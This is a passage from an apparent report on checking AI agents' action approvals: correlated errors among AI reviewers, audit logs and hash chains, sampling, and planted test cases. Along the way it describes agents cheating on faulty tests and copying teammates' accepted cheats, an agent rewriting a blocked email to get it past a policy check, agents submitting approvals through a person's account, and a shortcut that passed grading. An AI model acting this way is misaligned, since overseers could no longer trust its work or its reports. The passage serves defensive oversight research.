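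If a command had needed approval from both, the machine would have caught 800 of the testers' 910 misses, and the testers would have caught six of the machine's 116. In real use, the numbers would depend on what each reviewer knew about the other. A person who knows that software has already allowed a command may check it less carefully.

### Evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes

Human reviewers are expensive, so the second reviewer is usually another language model. In 2025, two groups found that models make similar mistakes, and that more capable models make more similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same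 company agreed more often, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and also found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right to the Qwen model's 41%.

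Using the 60% as *ρ* in the formula would be a mistake. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but the only wrong answer about a bad action is to allow it, so two approvers who are both wrong about a bad action always agree. More recent studies measure how often both are wrong on the same case, which is the rate that matters.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation of their errors, *ρ*, was 0.39. Using a formula from survey statistics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) for *k* judges, Kohli calculates that the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the formula never gives more than about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared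 with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time.

Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that the judges share. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and wrong on about 29 of those. The models are now well out of date, and people also disagree on many of the questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to approving commands. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product data for online shops, found a similar average correlation, 0.36, and about 2.6 effective votes, although that panel did perform better than each of its members.

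Taking the second reviewer from another company helps less than one would hope. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt does. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap came from each model's overall error rate, which changing the family doesn't fix. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

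Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. An organisation could likewise ask its approvers whether the user's permission covers a target and, separately, whether the target falls outside it. This method only catches models that contradict themselves, so two approvers that consistently hold the same false belief would pass.

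### A different reviewer with the same information

A reviewer model from another company still depends on the information it is given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in code review, a reviewer that isn't told what the code is supposed to do "is still checking code against code, not code against intent." Different training makes some of the reviewer's errors independent of the first model's, but no reviewer can find a departure from a requirement that nobody wrote down.

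The tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that approval has the same problem. Most of the out-of-scope actions in their study broke a rule that nobody had stated, so a second approver with the same inputs would also have had to guess. A second reviewer who knew the team's rules would have helped more than another model that didn't know them.

Sometimes the same model both writes and reviews the work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which shares its underlying model with the Codex agent. They watch for signs that the reviewer is too lenient with its own work. Its comments led to a correction 46% of the time on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of the time on changes written by people. They consider it similarly effective on both.

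That comparison covers only the comments the reviewer made. To study what it missed, the researchers tested it on known bugs. It found a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time to think. This could mean that the model has trouble noticing its own kind of mistake, or just that Codex's bugs are harder to find. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out any bug that both generations of reviewer miss, which is the kind that a study of shared mistakes most needs.

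Self-review is common in public code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 code changes that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 changes had both kinds of review). GitHub's Copilot did most of the self-reviews.

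The products don't appear to approve their own work without scrutiny. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own work, while Codex showed almost no difference. But a small number of changes with very many comments account for most of the gap, and the two groups of changes may differ in size, language and difficulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn against attributing the gap to who reviewed whom. Two products can also run on the same model, so comparing products is not the same as comparing models. Above all, nobody knows which of these changes contained defects, so the data can't show how many the reviewers missed. To measure that, the researchers suggest an experiment in which the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one each review the same code for known defects.

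### Grading old sessions again

Correlated mistakes also complicate Anthropic's comparison of manual and machine approval, because a model judged the harm. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The model scored harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Scores of 7 or more counted as serious, but manual approval did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

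Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all the sessions, which came from accounts that allow the company to use their data. The percentages are therefore shares of flagged sessions, and they depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them contained serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe.

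Something like this could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the safety systems more to react to. It could also happen if the systems flag attempts that the approver then blocks, in which case a low share of actual harm would be partly due to the approver. The announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect could also be the reverse, making auto mode look worse than it is.

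The grader misses things too, probably in a way that favours auto mode. Any harm left in an auto mode session has already got past one model. If the grader resembles that model, it will tend to miss the same things, but it has no particular reason to miss what a tired person would. Anthropic doesn't name the grader in its announcement, but it was probably one of the company's own models.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents attempt 100 seriously harmful actions under human approval and another 100 under machine approval, and that people allow 80 and the machine approver allows ten. The grader misses 10% of harmful actions overall. If its misses are independent of people's, it finds 72 of the 80. If its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the machine approver's, it misses 55% of the harmful actions the approver allowed and finds only four or five of the ten.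 Machine approval lets through one-eighth as many harmful actions in this example, but the grader's counts would make it look like about one-sixteenth.

People could check the grader by grading some of the sessions themselves, without knowing which mode each came from or what score the model gave it. They would need to include sessions the safety systems never flagged, because grading only flagged sessions wouldn't reveal what those systems missed. A few hundred sessions would be enough to reveal a large bias, but probably not to determine the exact ratio between two such low rates.

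### When each reviewer relies on the others

The formula treats a reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but adding a second reviewer may change how carefully the first one works. People are less likely to step in when others could do it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. They asked either one agent or a team of AI agents, with a manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

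With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the remaining two. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, keeping false news out of recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

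The transcripts suggest why the sepsis teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, they consistently explained the gap for only one model. If every agent keeps to its assigned part, as instructed, no agent looks after the whole program, but an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also be dangerous.

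Reviews didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any file. The experiments used only Claude models, and the agents were writing software, not approving commands. Still, two approvers could easily behave the same way, each approving a doubtful command because it expects the other to check it.

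Agents can also learn from one another's approved work, so if a reviewer wrongly approves one action, other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% did it anyway. Others worked in teams and shared a record showing whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece of code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

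Reversing the approval afterwards only partly stopped agents from copying the cheat. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. Warnings also worked less well once the check had accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that acceptance, compared with 20% if it showed no verdict.

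Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents, and approved only one of 172 cheats. A reviewer can evidently catch cheating by agents that run on the same model, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. But rejected cheats stayed in the record, where they showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves.

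Models differ a great deal in how readily they copy accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied one. For models that do copy, Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps. An organisation that removed them would need to keep a separate copy, where the agents cannot access it, for anyone who later has to check the reviewer's decisions.

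## Audit logs and sampling of past approvals

An audit log is a lasting record of actions and approval decisions, which an organisation can keep without ever auditing it. In an audit, somebody examines the record and can act on what they find, for example by restoring lost work, changing the approver's rules or suspending an agent.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Auditable Agents*. They call a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Auditing is the work of establishing those things. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes logging this work too, with one record for each problem an auditor finds and another for the repair, so that an organisation can't easily forget a problem it has found.

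In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose giving independent auditors a great deal of power at companies that build advanced AI. An auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. An auditor of approvals probably needs less power than that, but at least enough to get the approver's rules changed.

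### What an approval record needs

An auditor needs six things to judge a past approval. A complete record for the agent that deleted the remote copies of some "old branches" might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for the deleted branches | What an auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Clean up old branches" | Whether the user permitted the deletion |
| Action and target | The delete command and the name of every branch it matched | Whose work the agent deleted |
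| What the approver saw | The user's message and the agent's commands, but not the server's list of branches | Whether the approver was careless or uninformed |
| Decision and reason | Allowed, because the user had asked for a clean-up | Where the approver's judgment went wrong |
| Version | The approver's model, instructions and rules on that day | Whether a later version has already fixed the mistake |
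| Outcome | The branches that disappeared and the last saved version of each | What needs repair |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a fact that no log entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the log holds. They admit that this isn't a deep result, but people who design logs do leave such gaps. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, find one in AIMS, a draft internet standard for identifying agents. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could record that the agent deleted branches without naming any of them.

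An auditor who looks at the server's list of branches knows more than the approver did. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) therefore calls for keeping enough of the original inputs to check the decision again under the same conditions. If the decision looks reasonable on those inputs, the approver needs better information, and stricter instructions may not help.

Audit logs often lack the approver's reason. Claude Code's quick filter outputs a single word, so it gives no explanation for the actions it allows, which are the great majority. An auditor could ask the model afterwards why it allowed an action, but the answer would be new text rather than a record of the original decision. Yang and colleagues found that the approver can give different verdicts on the same action, so running it again may not reproduce that decision either. When an approver applies written rules, *A Five-Plane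 Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which clauses led to the decision, so that whoever wrote the rules can find the clause at fault.

The log should also include blocked actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person to approve the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or got around the rule.

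Even a complete log can be wrong about who made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents used a person's account to submit approvals for 71 changes to the company's code, 43 of which had reached the live product by the end of the study. An auditor would probably have thought the technical lead had approved them. The paper recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people's accounts approve changes.

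### How a hash chain reveals changes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Several recent proposals protect it with a **hash chain**. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

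| Entry | Decision | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: allowed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Delete the remote branches: allowed | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Upload finished work: allowed | b94a | 20d7 |

If somebody later changes "allowed" to "blocked" in entry 2, a program that recalculates the fingerprints gets e35f for that entry, but entry 3 still contains b94a, so the chain is broken. To hide the change, the forger has to put e35f into entry 3, which changes entry 3's own fingerprint from 20d7 to, say, 91c8. In a longer log, the forger would have to change every later entry too.

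Anyone who controls the whole log can do this quickly, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. The forgery can be detected only if somebody else has kept the original log's last fingerprint, 20d7, because the rewritten log ends in 91c8. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that lets operators fetch the latest fingerprint and store it elsewhere for this purpose. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator who keeps both the log and the only copy of the fingerprint.

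Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with logs of 10,000 invented events to test what tampering a hash chain reveals. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's fingerprint. The chain never revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the history and shows a different one to each party. Storing fingerprints for each batch of 100 entries made changes to the last entry detectable. To detect forks, they also had to publish the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

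They consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. For an internal audit, they think a hash chain is enough if the organisation stores it on a system that doesn't allow later changes.

None of this takes much time, storage or money. Their full system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so 50 agents that each take 120 actions an hour would produce about 74 megabytes of log a day. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for such logs, with a hash chain and mandatory fields that include the agent's identity and the outcome of each action.

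Logs can contain passwords and private messages, which an organisation may not want to keep forever. *aiAuthZ* lets the organisation make old content unreadable without breaking the chain, because the fingerprints don't depend on the stored text. An auditor can then still confirm that the approver allowed an action, but may no longer be able to judge whether the approver should have allowed it.

### Missing and false entries

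A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the log is complete. An agent's log usually comes from its **harness**, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out its requests. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of the programming agent aider leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

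Logs also have unintended gaps. The harness of SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found requests missing from 19 of 28 logs for one of the models they tested. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

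Reading a log carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether somebody has altered it. Three language models that read an agent's logs could name the fault it had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they did much worse at telling whether researchers had changed one item in a log. One model noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched ones. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. People voting in groups of three noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

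What worked was a second record that the harness couldn't write to. A separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records shows what the harness left out and what it made up. In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. (It did report gaps in 15 of those logs, but the gaps were real, because SWE-agent had dropped requests again.)

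The second record needs to cover actions as well as messages. Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its log. The record of messages then contained the same false result, but the record of processes showed that the test had failed. The method also accepted all 35 fabricated entries that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, until the researchers let each sentence count only once. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so it's unclear how well the comparison works on logs of jobs that take days.

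For the deleted branches, the Git server could keep the second record, since every deletion has to go through it. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server's log lists four. A person may have sent the extra email from the same account, so it doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule. Zhao and colleagues show that the firm's statement is easier to refute than to support. One email known to have come from the agent without approval is enough to refute it, but supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records.

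### How many approvals to check

Even with a trustworthy log, nobody can re-examine every approval, so auditors check a sample. The arithmetic is the same as for clean test cases, with the share of wrong approvals, *f*, in place of the miss rate. To rule out a given *f* with 95% confidence, auditors need a clean random sample of *n* approvals, where

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

which is roughly 3/*f*.

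| Share of wrong approvals to rule out | Clean sample needed | Work at five minutes per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) applies this arithmetic to checking election results. Unless the log is small, its size hardly affects how many approvals need checking. Rivest's comparison is that a handful of well-mixed sand tells you as much about a beach as about a bucket. Checking a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. An organisation that checks 1% of 10,000 approvals looks at 100 of them, and if it finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 3%.

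A sample that contains mistakes is still useful, but each mistake raises the upper limit that the sample sets on the error rate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which is for financial auditors, puts the error rate below 1.0% if a sample of 300 items contains no errors, below 1.6% if it contains one, and below 2.1% if it contains two.

Finding that at most 1% of approvals are wrong is weak evidence that the approver works when bad actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is bad, an approver that allows everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, and a random sample of 299 of its approvals would contain no wrong ones 74% of the time. With a sample of 2,995, that would happen only 5% of the time, compared with about 60% for an approver that misses 17% of bad actions.

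### Checking the riskiest approvals more often

Auditors who sample approvals at random spend most of their time on harmless actions. Suppose a log contains 100,000 approvals, of which 1,000 allowed something hard to reverse, such as deleting shared data or publishing code, and that 20 approvals were wrong, including 17 in this risky group. A random sample of 300 from the whole log has about a 6% chance of including any of the 20. A random sample of 300 from the risky group has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 17, and includes about five on average.

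*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring against agents' mistakes, used a sample like this to check its risk ratings. The sample of 300 programming runs included all 117 rated high-risk. Most of the rest were rated medium-risk, and the researchers favoured those with signs of trouble, such as an unresolved outcome.

But a sample of risky approvals doesn't describe the rest of the log. If auditors find five mistakes among 300 of the 1,000 risky approvals, they can estimate that the group contains about 17, but they still know nothing about the other 99,000. Even if they also check 300 of those at random and find no mistakes, there could be up to about 990 wrong approvals left. Most of these should be minor if the risk ratings are good, and the random checks test whether they are. Random checks also make it harder for an attacker to avoid auditors by sticking to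 actions that look safe.

Someone still has to decide what counts as risky. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, allows both statistical and nonstatistical sampling in its standard *AS 2315* and requires professional judgment for either.

### Mistakes that auditors don't recognise

All these sample sizes assume that auditors recognise every wrong approval they examine. Rivest makes the same assumption about voting machines. It is reasonable there because a hand count of the paper ballots shows whether the machine was right. Auditors of approvals seldom have such decisive evidence. For example, an auditor may need to ask the user what "old branches" meant, and the user may not remember.

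If auditors recognise only a share *r* of wrong approvals, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 299 is about 1% divided by *r*. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects, and auditors with the same success rate could rule out only error rates above about 2.6%. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the limit would be 7.4%, and auditors would need a clean sample of about 2,200 to bring it down to 1%. Auditors have more time than those testers and should do better, but an organisation has to measure how much better, for instance by planting known mistakes in the sample.

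Agreement between auditors can't replace this measurement. In the insurance study, an expert reviewed suggested labels for the 300 runs and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels may have been good, but people also tend to accept suggestions they are shown. A model that grades old approvals can miss the same kinds of errors as the approver.

A mistake can also stay hidden because the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within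 the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices. In **steering**, people set an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. In **real-time monitoring**, they watch it work and step in if necessary. In **post-hoc auditing**, they reconstruct what it did after it has finished. They argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

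- adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do
- sufficient observation of what it is doing
- meaningful control over its behaviour
- timely intervention when it fails

In their view, developers focus on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to tell when to intervene.

Auditors also have trouble observing what agents did, because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, an auditor would need half an hour to read them, and about 150 hours to read a sample of 299 such logs. Even then, the auditor might not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or dropped a constraint. Passi and Singh advise against asking the agent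 to explain itself, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. They would prefer that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps that led to it.

They also recommend that organisations secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt an agent. Otherwise, an organisation may have to depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong. The fieldwork describes individual cases in detail but doesn't count them, so it can't show how often audits fail. It also covers agents' work as a whole, whereas an auditor can usually judge a single approval from a much shorter record.

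### Damage that an audit can't undo

The main objection to relying on logs is that they come too late. If an approver lets an agent erase the only copy of a database or publish a password, a record of the decision won't restore the data or make the password secret again.

A log sometimes helps repair the damage, though many actions leave nothing to restore. For example, a Git branch is a name that points to a saved version of the code. If the log includes that version's identifier, someone can usually recreate a deleted branch, provided the server hasn't yet cleared out the unused version.

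A more general reply is that approvers make similar decisions over and over, so finding one mistake can prevent later ones. Anthropic has used past cases in this way. It tuned its approver's quick filter on the same 52 dangerous actions that it used to test the approver, some of which people had flagged only afterwards. (This probably makes the filter's 6.6% miss rate look better than it is.)

Some evidence suggests that such corrections carry over to new cases, although it comes from deliberate attacks, not audits. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the approver, and Anthropic strengthened the approver against them. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened approver caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have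 caught. An organisation that corrects its approver should therefore also retest it on old cases.

The amount of damage done before a correction depends on how soon somebody audits the approvals. If about one bad action an hour gets past the approver, as in the earlier example with 50 agents, up to 24 can happen before a daily audit and up to 168 before a weekly one. An organisation may be able to tolerate that if each mistake is small. But if a single mistake could ruin it, improving the approver's later decisions doesn't help, so the organisation has to review such actions carefully beforehand or make it impossible for the agent to take them.

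## Testing an approver with planted cases

A planted case is a test item with a known right answer, slipped into an approver's normal work. It lets testers measure the approver without having to spot its real mistakes. For example, a tester could write a request to delete one of the user's own branches, followed by a command that deletes that branch and a colleague's. The tester can be sure that the approver should block the command, without being a better judge than the approver, because the tester decided whose branches the command would delete.

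A tester can measure an approver's miss rate by planting actions it should block, and its false-block rate by planting actions it should allow. The tester has to decide the right answers without looking at the approver's verdicts, as Yang and colleagues did when they labelled actions for their tests of coding agents.

Planting also saves time. If one action in a thousand is bad, an organisation would have to review about 300,000 ordinary actions to find the 299 bad ones needed to rule out a 1% miss rate.

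### Ann, Bob and the till

Paying someone to check things is difficult if only they know whether they did. The economist David Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a contract that uses planted cases to give a monitor a reason to do the work, even when it takes effort and nobody else can observe the result.

Rahman's 2010 working paper begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the money in the till and hires Bob to compare it with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report that result without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

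Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. When she has taken some, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and when she hasn't, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

This assumes that nobody else takes money. If a waiter steals $20 on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for telling the truth. An organisation that tests approvers can avoid this problem by scoring only the cases it planted, instead of assuming that all the others are harmless.

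Rahman then works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner tells Friday either to work, with probability *μ*, or to shirk, and Robinson doesn't know which. Robinson can check on Friday or rest, and resting is worth 1 to him. If the owner told Friday to work and Robinson reports that he worked, she pays Robinson 1/*μ*. If she told Friday to shirk and Robinson reports that he shirked, she pays Robinson 1/(1 − *μ*). Any other report earns him nothing.

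| What Robinson does | Value of rest | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0 | *μ* × 1/*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × 1/(1 − *μ*) = 2 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "worked" | 1 | *μ* × 1/*μ* = 1 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "shirked" | 1 | (1 − *μ*) × 1/(1 − *μ*) = 1 | 2 |

Checking and guessing are worth the same to Robinson, so he loses nothing by checking. Any larger payment makes checking better. If the owner raises both payments by 10%, Robinson earns 2.2 by checking and 2.1 by guessing.

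She doesn't need Robinson to check every day. Working costs Friday 1 as well. If she has Robinson check on a random tenth of days and pays Friday 10 whenever a check confirms that he worked as told, Friday earns an average of 1 for each day's work, which just covers his effort.

These payments can also be used to score an approver. If Friday's shirking counts as a bad action and a report that he worked counts as an approval, Robinson's average payment is 2 minus his miss rate minus his false-block rate, no matter how rare bad actions are. A perfect approver scores 2, and one that allows everything or blocks everything scores 1. On the ambiguous operations tasks in the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's approver scored 1.09 and Codex's scored 0.97, so neither did much better or worse than guessing. When the researchers replayed the actions with the user's limits stated, Claude Code's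 approver scored 1.90.

### Why nobody has to monitor the monitor

The regress argument depends on the assumption that only another overseer can check an overseer. Ann oversees Bob by comparing his report with something she did herself, so she never has to count the money or judge whether he counted it well.

Robinson might still depart from his instructions. If a departure changes his reports, the owner can use her secret instructions to Friday to detect it and make it unprofitable. If it never changes his reports, whatever Friday does, she can't detect it but doesn't need to. For example, if Robinson is told to watch from the field but watches from a hilltop, and his reports are just as accurate, the owner can still use them to catch Friday when he shirks. Robinson might then depart from this new habit, and then from the next one. Rahman shows that this series ends without a second monitor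 if Robinson has only finitely many options. Robinson can then behave in some way that still catches Friday and leaves Robinson with no profitable departure that the owner can't detect.

Ann could get out of paying Bob's wage by lying about whether she took money. Rahman's basic model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can verify the secret instructions afterwards. He also describes a version with two workers in which the payments among the workers and the monitor always add up to zero, so the owner neither gains nor loses money and has no reason to lie.

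The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner said, because then both can rest. Rahman points out that they might also keep quiet, and adjusts the payments so that Friday gains nothing by telling. But he concedes that no payments can stop Robinson from buying the information. A similar disclosure happened in 2006, when government inspectors secretly tested security at several American airports. Defense Daily reports that officials of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency under test, sent staff a warning that disclosed the testers' methods and described one of the testers.

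The payments can also become impractically large. Checking costs Robinson 1, so if the owner tells Friday to shirk one day in ten, she has to pay Robinson 10 for reporting it. If Friday shirks one day in a thousand, she has to pay 1,000. She can reduce the payment by testing more often, but then she loses more of Friday's work. Rahman suggests replacing the shirking with something harmless, such as having Friday change the colour of his socks. The equivalent for an approver is a planted command that can't run even if the approver allows it.

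Rahman lists many such arrangements. Shops hire "mystery shoppers" to test their staff, and some police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers who rate image quality sometimes receive images whose quality is already known.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports plant cases on a large scale. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, a technique known as **threat image projection**. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the planted weapon removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

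*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of results for 728 screeners at a European airport. The airport planted images of weapons in the scans of 2.9% of bags, about 1.2 million images in total. The data show how many planted weapons each screener found, but not how many harmless bags each one stopped, so a screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect score. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of bags, including harmless ones.

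To test whether the scores were reliable, Buser and colleagues split each screener's planted images into two groups and compared the results. If scores reflect skill, screeners who do well on one group should also do well on the other. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

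The number of images needed follows from a standard formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 100 images give 0.7, then 200 give 0.82, and it takes almost 400 to reach 0.9.

The scores became less reliable over the four years. In the final six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, more than any screener saw in that time. By then most screeners found nearly all the planted weapons, so their scores differed little. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as few as a tenth of them each year.

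Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted weapons also found more of the real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for planted ones. The scores are therefore good for comparing screeners, but a screener's score probably overstates the share of real items they find.

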